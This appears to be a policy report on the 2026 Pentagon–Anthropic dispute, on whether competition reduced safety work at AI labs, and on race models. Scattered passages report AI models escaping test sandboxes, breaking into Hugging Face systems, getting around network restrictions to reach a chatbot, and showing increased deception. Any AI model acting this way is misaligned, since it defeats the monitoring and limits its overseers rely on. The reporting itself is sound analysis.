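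He put that argument into practice mainly through deadlines. Officials were to install new frontier models within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials had to remove "blockers", and a monthly Barrier Removal Board could waive any requirement not set by statute. One of seven lead projects, Agent Network, was to develop AI agents to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

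Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon would measure success by how fast it adopts AI rather than how reliably the AI works. The objection is mostly fair, although Hegseth also asked for measures of AI's effect on missions. He claimed that the danger from delay outweighs the danger from misaligned AI, but he estimated neither, so the claim is a statement of priorities. A rare but serious fault in a new model is also hard to find within 30 days.

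Hegseth also wanted models without usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had been negotiating over the same demand since the previous autumn. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of the dispute, most of which neither side contested. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. When the Pentagon asked it to remove every restriction before Claude could join the GenAI.mil platform, Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

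Anthropic said it banned the use of Claude in autonomous weapons because the model was not yet reliable enough, and a mistake could kill people. It defended its ban on surveillance by arguing that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

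The Pentagon mainly objected that a private company should not restrict lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. An officer in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a supplier to decide. But the exceptions Anthropic offered would have loosened its bans, and the court found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in military decisions.

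Michael was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the incident raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

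### The ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military business, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to keep using and the second that the military needs it.

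Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work.

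On 2 March Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security in a four-page memo, the government's only written explanation for the designation. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged its measures in two courts on 9 March. The California court soon temporarily blocked the measures before it. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court did not want to manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". The exclusion from Pentagon systems therefore stayed in force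 throughout.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | In effect, yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
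| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Congress had written Section 3252 to stop hidden sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. She also thought the security rationale was a pretext. Michael had written his memo one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. He was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, and Pentagon rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official. On 17 March he warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates. Meanwhile, other parts of the government were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new model, Mythos. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis to forbid military contractors from dealing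 with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The judges replied that the Pentagon cannot use models "trapped in amber" and needs new versions, whose behavior Anthropic influences through training. Hegseth's strategy strengthens this argument, because a customer that installs every new model within 30 days has to trust the company that trains it.

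But the same is true of every lab. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and said that a lack of trust set Anthropic apart. On the majority's reading, the 2018 law could therefore cover almost any AI supplier, and the defence secretary would decide which to exclude. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She thought the law applied only to deliberate, deceptive interference.

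Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, one of the two judges later in the majority worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and the other called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had cited similar concerns about unpredictability as its reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. If the judges are right about the technology, that supports caution about Anthropic as a supplier, but it also supports the company's limit on autonomous weapons.

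The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier. The two sides were fighting over the additional penalties. Anthropic told the California court that the measures at issue there could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement.

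### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves all contractors less certain about what could count as a supply-chain risk.

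Legal commentators disagree about the merits. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the government, arguing that the military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product, and that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. This is a better reason for the Pentagon to want a different supplier than for it to label Anthropic a security risk.

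By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In early March, without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's Maven system had switched months before. The Pentagon missed its deadline by a few weeks.

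Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on any single model, because the leading lab can change from month to month. This is a sound reason to have several suppliers, and it would apply even if Anthropic had accepted every demand. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He gave no test results, and he had reason to defend the change because he had forced it.

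For unclassified use, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August. The Pentagon had also planned to include Claude, but the dispute prevented it, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

### What the other labs agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his company's place, so his opinion needs independent support.

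Some evidence of what the labs had agreed to emerged in September, after The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) found that under the 2025 agreements all four labs had promised prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Some of the prototypes were meant to automate decisions. Anthropic had therefore agreed to a good deal of military work before it objected to two uses.

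In the most disputed clause, from a revised OpenAI contract, the Pentagon asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". Models usually refuse requests because their developers have trained them to treat such requests as harmful. OpenAI told Biddle (2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*) that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract did not contain it.

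The disputed clause is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but the records do not establish whether OpenAI accepted it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages was marked as a draft. A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government signed some version of the revision on 6 February. A government lawyer confirmed that the disputed text was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

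The Pentagon could have had an innocent reason for asking for a model that refuses as little as possible. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to arrange a fix. The military needs to ask about weapons, just as a disease agency needs to ask about dangerous germs. But such a model would also be less likely to decline an order that was unlawful or based on a mistake.

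Much less is known about Google and xAI. When The Intercept published its findings, it had received only OpenAI's contract for classified networks and was still waiting for the others. Grok and ChatGPT both joined GenAI.mil after the July deadline for "any lawful use" language, which suggests xAI and OpenAI accepted some form of it. Staff did not always agree with their employers, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

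### Early access and the June withdrawal

While the Pentagon was fighting a company's limits on military use of its models, other officials were extending the government's influence over AI companies. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

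On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued that the result was licensing in practice. No law requires a lab to get permission to release a model, but a lab that has seen the government take a competitor's models off the market will want officials' approval first. Early access gives officials a chance to object, and export controls let them enforce the objection.

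One withdrawal and one limited release are too few to show that labs always need approval, so a longer record would strengthen the argument. An ordinary licensing system would also have published standards and a way to appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without published standards, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are holding models back because they are dangerous or for some other reason, and a lab in a dispute with the Pentagon has reason to worry that officials might hold back its models for reasons other than danger.

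### Company terms, contracts and law

Limits on military AI can come from a lab's general terms of use, from a contract with the armed forces, or from law. An agency might be legally able to buy the location records of millions of Americans and want to use a model to work out who met whom.

An AI lab can forbid military use of its models in its terms, and later lift the ban, without anyone else's approval. In 2024 OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons.

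A contract is harder to change because both sides have to agree. But the government can refuse to sign, as it did with Anthropic, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know what the parties agreed. Contracts are also hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or a worried contractor, and it could not shut off an installed model. A lab can train a model to refuse requests that would breach the contract, which works without the lab monitoring use, but the Pentagon targeted this kind of limit when it asked for minimal refusals.

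A law would apply whichever model the agency used, so the agency could not avoid it by changing supplier. Elected representatives would also set the limit, which answers the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives. But "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does. In the example, the agency could go ahead because no law forbids it, and Anthropic's concern was that many uses of AI fall into such gaps. Laws are slow to pass, and secrecy makes breaches of them hard to detect too.

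The three approaches work best together. A contract can cover a new danger until Congress acts, and a law can stop the government from favoring the suppliers that object least.

### What Congress proposed

For autonomous weapons, the main existing rule is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clearly defining the phrase. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the yearly defence authorisation bill that would turn this requirement into law and explain it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions:

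- People must be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control.
- The system must keep records of which targets it selected and why.
- The Pentagon must test systems under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt.
- A central database must record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI must not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

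The draft came mostly from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It is stricter than "any lawful use" alone, but it does not adopt Anthropic's limits. The senators largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. They left out a proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. Their protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in other Democrats' bills and left Anthropic's second concern largely unaddressed.

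The testing rules could also prove weak in practice. The Pentagon office responsible for them faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut, and Hegseth had told officials to treat testing as a possible obstacle to speed.

The general framework that the Senate committee approved in June was a draft with no legal force. The compromise bill of 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. That section, in the part of the bill on Army purchases, is much narrower than the Senate committee's framework.

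### Can one lab hold a limit?

Anthropic never agreed to remove either of its limits, but the Pentagon still got frontier AI on terms closer to those it wanted. Within about six months, the armed forces had replaced Claude in most of their classified work. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 had a similar result, but this time the replacements came from Anthropic's direct competitors, which had comparable models.

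A buyer that needs only one willing supplier can get around a limit unless every capable supplier keeps it. If each of Anthropic's three rivals had independently had an 80% chance of also refusing, the chance of all three refusing would have been only 51%. Their decisions were not independent, though, because once one lab accepts, the others have less to gain from refusing, and the treatment of Anthropic made refusal look more damaging.

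How much Anthropic lost depended heavily on the courts. The company could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer because it earned nearly all its money elsewhere. Losing every customer that also did business with the military could have been far worse, but within weeks the California court blocked the measure that threatened this. A smaller lab, or one that sold mainly to governments, might have given in before any judge ruled.

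Anthropic also had some leverage because its technology was hard to replace. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. A lab with a clearly better model can therefore refuse more government demands than one with equally good rivals. This gives even a cautious lab a reason to keep racing to stay at the frontier.

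The refusal may have affected public debate more than military practice. It led to court records that showed how the Pentagon negotiates, and within months several senators had proposed limits on the same two uses. The timing suggests that the dispute encouraged those bills, but members of Congress had sought a ban on AI nuclear launch decisions as early as 2023.

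## Whether competition has reduced safety work at the labs, 2023 to 2026

A lab that must stay at the frontier to keep its customers, investors and bargaining power has a reason to cut anything that slows it down, including safety work. Early game-theory models predicted that labs would often do this. Testing that prediction requires knowing how the labs' investment in safety changed, including any delays to releases for safety reasons.

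Good evidence that competition had reduced safety work would show that the work shrank or fell short of what the lab had planned, and would identify the competitor. It would also include a reason to think the competitor caused the change, such as an internal message or a pattern of shorter tests just before rivals' launches. The closest case is OpenAI's testing in 2025, but it depends on anonymous sources.

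### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its new models for dangerous abilities. Some testers of o3 had less than a week, whereas testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, and The Decoder describes a new system of automated tests backed by in-depth reviews.

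The length of a testing period is an imperfect measure of how thorough the testing was. An automated test can ask a model thousands of dangerous questions overnight, which would take a team weeks. But it covers only the problems its designers thought of, and a skilled person may need weeks to find the others. OpenAI faced weaker competition when it tested GPT-4, which fits the sources' explanation. It also had less practice at testing then, which would have slowed the work.

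### Two policies on competitors

The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

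The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose a rival's unprotected model already gives an attacker 90% of the help that any model could. A second model with slightly better safeguards would add little to the danger, so OpenAI could release it even if it would have been unacceptable as the only such model. If every lab reasoned this way, the least careful one would lower the requirements for all of them. OpenAI's leaders would also decide whether their own company met the condition, since the *Preparedness Framework* allows them to reject their safety advisers' recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

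The clause allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards but does not itself reduce them. If OpenAI keeps its promise to announce any adjustment, outsiders can see whether it has used the clause.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

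Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company therefore divided its policy into steps it will take whatever its rivals do and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

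In some areas, Anthropic promises much less on its own than it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of use. But it thinks the industry as a whole should make a strong case that even such a team could not misuse or steal the model, which would probably require security at about SL4, a demanding level defined by RAND. Rivalry also makes good security more expensive, because labs have to guard their models against each other, which they would not have to do if they all followed a common safety regime.

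Anthropic also aims to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. This is how a player behaves in a stag hunt, and it would help only if labs could check on each other.

Anthropic's revision is clear evidence that competition weakened a promise, but much poorer evidence that competition reduced safety work, because the company wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The old promise might have failed anyway when it was needed, since Anthropic could rewrite it at any time, and eventually did.

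### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into some systems at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

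On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that it was moving safety work into the more secure computing environments first.

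OpenAI slowed down while its losses were growing and its revenue was lower than Anthropic's. Liu (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Days before OpenAI slowed down, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. A simple model of a race would not predict that the company with lower revenue would slow down alone.

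The second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September an AI agent that was supposed to look up information got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Beijing Business Today (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned the training run. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, as it later described in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

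Safety may not have been OpenAI's only motive for the pause. The company was short of computing power, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Liu quotes online commenters who suspected that a safety pause could be marketing or an excuse for a disappointing training run, which outsiders can't easily rule out. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a genuine effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left. If he is right, competition for scarce researchers gave OpenAI a reason to be careful.

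The pauses were also short, at two weeks and 11 days. Altman expected the first pause to affect later releases more than the next one. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, no more than five weeks after it first suspected that the model had critical hacking abilities. The pauses therefore show that a lab can stop briefly while its rivals continue, but not that it would stop for six months.

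### A withheld model, outside evaluators and a weaker hacker

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that tests had also found more deception.

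OpenAI's decision to give up a nearly finished product is some of the best evidence that safety can outweigh competitive pressure, especially since customers pay for persistence in an agent. But a business would not want an agent that lies or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Its losses were limited too, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later.

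Two labs also let outsiders examine their work more closely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but cannot veto the reports. About a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI may have acted partly because Anthropic had, in which case the rivalry increased safety work. The arrangements use little of the labs' computing power but risk embarrassing them and slowing releases.

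The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible gain. Few ordinary customers need a model that can attack computers, so the commercial cost was probably smaller than the drop in the score suggests. The precaution matters more for Moonshot than it would for a closed lab, because Moonshot cannot monitor how people use its open-weight models. However, a buyer with the right data could train some of the missing skill back in.

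### What staff feared in November

By late 2026, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Researchers told her they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

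The employees know more about unreleased models than any outsider does. But they were describing what they feared executives would do, and Mills mentions no cancelled test or reduced budget. She also doesn't name a competitor, either another American lab or China. A lab with no competitors would still want to make money from an expensive model, so fearing that executives will seek profit isn't quite the same as fearing that they will race.

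Both companies denied that they would put profit first. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

Mills also describes a debate about keeping future frontier models inside the companies. If companies did this, delayed releases would be a worse measure of safety investment, because a lab could withhold a model from the public while using it to build a more powerful one.

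### The available figures

Labs publish few figures on what they spend on safety, and those figures are hard to compare. The most specific recent one is OpenAI's August 2026 estimate that its monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the inference (running models, not training them) it monitored. This figure is separate from OpenAI's abandoned promise to devote 20% of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligence.

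Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and uses 30 of them for inference that it has to monitor. Monitoring then takes another 6 units, while the old promise would have required 20. Monitoring also catches bad behaviour by today's models, whereas the promised research was supposed to make future models controllable.

Beijing Business Today reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its safety and reliability teams after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The newspaper does not attribute the number to Anthropic. Reliability also includes keeping the service running, so some of the 150 may have done work that most people would not call safety.

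Independent ratings cover more labs but measure something different. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the July 2025 edition, six experts considered 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 |
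|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− |
| xAI | D− | D |
| Meta | F | D |
| Zhipu | D | F |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F |

In July 2025 no company scored above a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. Five of the six companies graded twice had improved during a period of intense competition, which does not fit a general collapse in safety work. However, the institute changed its indicators between editions, and a company can raise its grade by publishing a document about work it was already doing. The grades do not measure spending, and the institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, which could influence its choice of indicators.

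METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares what the labs have promised in their written policies, including when they would halt development. Some of the promised work is now also required by law. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for meeting safety rules in California and the European Union, and it cannot lawfully drop that work just because a rival does less.

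### Commercial or military pressure?

The competitors that labs and their staff identify are a rough guide to which kind of pressure affected safety work.

| Case | Competitor identified | Safety work affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | Google, Meta and xAI | Less testing time |
| OpenAI's competitor clause, 2025 | Any frontier developer | Safeguards could be weaker |
| Anthropic's revised policy, February 2026 | Other AI developers | No promise to pause alone |
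| Staff fears, November 2026 | None | Unsafe releases feared |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | None | Training delayed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None | Release withheld |
| Outside evaluators, October and November 2026 | None | More independent scrutiny |
| Moonshot's training data, October 2026 | None | Some hacking skill given up |

The only competitors anyone identified were other developers. Nobody cited China's government or a military customer as the reason for doing less safety work. But the phrase "any frontier developer" includes Chinese labs, and a company might not admit publicly that it had cut tests to please the Pentagon.

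Anthropic published its revised policy on the day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over the military use of Claude, but the shared date is weak evidence that the Pentagon caused the revision. The two limits in that dispute came from Anthropic's terms of use, and the company kept them. The revision concerned a promise about catastrophic risks, and Anthropic defended the change by pointing to other developers.

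Governments have also both encouraged speed and restrained it. Hegseth wanted the military to use new models within 30 days of their release, but in June 2026 other American officials made Anthropic withdraw two models. Military contracts probably did not drive the labs' decisions about testing, because they were worth so little compared with commercial revenue.

Military rivalry may have had more influence on safety work through its effect on the law. Anthropic believes the best way to put its stricter recommendations into practice would be through outside bodies with authority over every relevant developer. In the 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration presented lighter regulation as part of winning a race for global dominance. If fear of China keeps Congress from passing rules that bind all the American labs, each lab remains exposed to commercial pressure from the others, even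 if the military never asks it to reduce testing.

In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI treats the commercial and national sides of AI development separately. It says that commercial competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. The distinction is useful, but a single release can serve both commercial and national purposes, and the company does not have to record which of them led it to hurry.

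### Races in a role-playing game

When researchers cannot observe the real decisions in a race, they can watch people make similar ones in a simulation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions, held over four years, of a game called Intelligence Rising. Current and future decision-makers played the leaders of governments and AI companies, choosing which technologies to develop and how to deal with one another, while facilitators decided the consequences.

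Races recurred and tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players also often negotiated international agreements, but these were not always robust. Good outcomes generally depended on cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. An unexpected crisis could change the direction of a game, much as the Hugging Face break-in was followed by OpenAI's first pause.

The game is better evidence of how people reason about a race than of how labs behave. The designers decided which technologies would be powerful and dangerous, and the facilitators decided what happened when a player took a risk. A player who cuts safety faces no real consequences and may do so out of curiosity. The study relies on the facilitators' experience of sessions that also served as training, so it can support a claim that races were common in the game but not a reliable estimate of how often they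 would occur in reality.

### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what OpenAI or Anthropic would have spent on safety without rivals. A lone lab might have tested each model for a year, but it might also have raised much less money and employed a far smaller safety team, or felt no need to prove itself more careful than anyone else. Both companies were founded partly out of distrust of another lab, so their histories would have been very different without competition.

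The labs' growth makes it harder to judge whether safety work has declined. If a lab raises its safety budget from $10 million to $20 million while its total budget grows from $100 million to $400 million, safety spending has doubled but its share of the budget has fallen from 10% to 5%. Which figure matters depends on how much more dangerous the new models are. Even if a lab raises both the amount and the share, its safety work could still fall further behind if the risk grows faster.

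Changes in safety work also tend to coincide with other changes. OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents, and its models had become much more capable of causing harm. A lab with no competitors might have had the same incidents later, or might have used the extra time to prevent them. Labs also choose what to reveal, and they have more reason to announce a pause than to disclose that they shortened a test.

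If labs published when testing of each model began and ended, how many testers took part and how much computing power they used, researchers could check whether labs tested less when a rival was about to launch. If a lab averaged six weeks of testing in quiet periods but three weeks before a rival's launch, that would be good evidence that competition affected the timing, especially if the pattern held at several labs. The data still couldn't show how long labs would test without competition, because every lab would have rivals all year round.

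## What newer models of the race show, 2025 to 2026

Since late 2025, economists and philosophers have published several new models of AI races. Researchers can use such models to calculate what nobody can observe, such as how fast labs would go if a common rule bound them all, but the results depend on the models' assumptions. In most of the new models, competitors go faster than would be best for them as a group. The models differ on whether greater danger would slow the competitors down.

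### Three labs and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares what happens when three identical labs each set their own speed with what happens when a rule sets the best speed for all three together. The model covers the "takeoff", from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between customers (a share $i$), capability research ($x$) and safety research ($s$), so that $i + x + s = 1$. In the main scenario, $s$ stays at 5% and each lab chooses $x$. A lab's total computing power doubles every six months.

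The danger at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S(t)}$$

Here λ (lambda) is the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet. $F$ is capability, which runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end, and $dF/dt$ is how fast it rises. $h(F)$ is the danger per month of having models that capable, and $k(F)$ is the danger of each further step up in capability. $S(t)$ is the safety knowledge built up by time $t$, and $e$ is about 2.72. A year of safety research at 5% adds about 1.03 to $S$, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been.

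Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives $H$, and the chance of a catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives $H = 0.12$ and a chance of about 11%.

Delay exposes everyone to dangerous models for longer, but it also lets labs reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge. In the main scenario, the extra knowledge matters more. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

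### Why the racing labs go so fast

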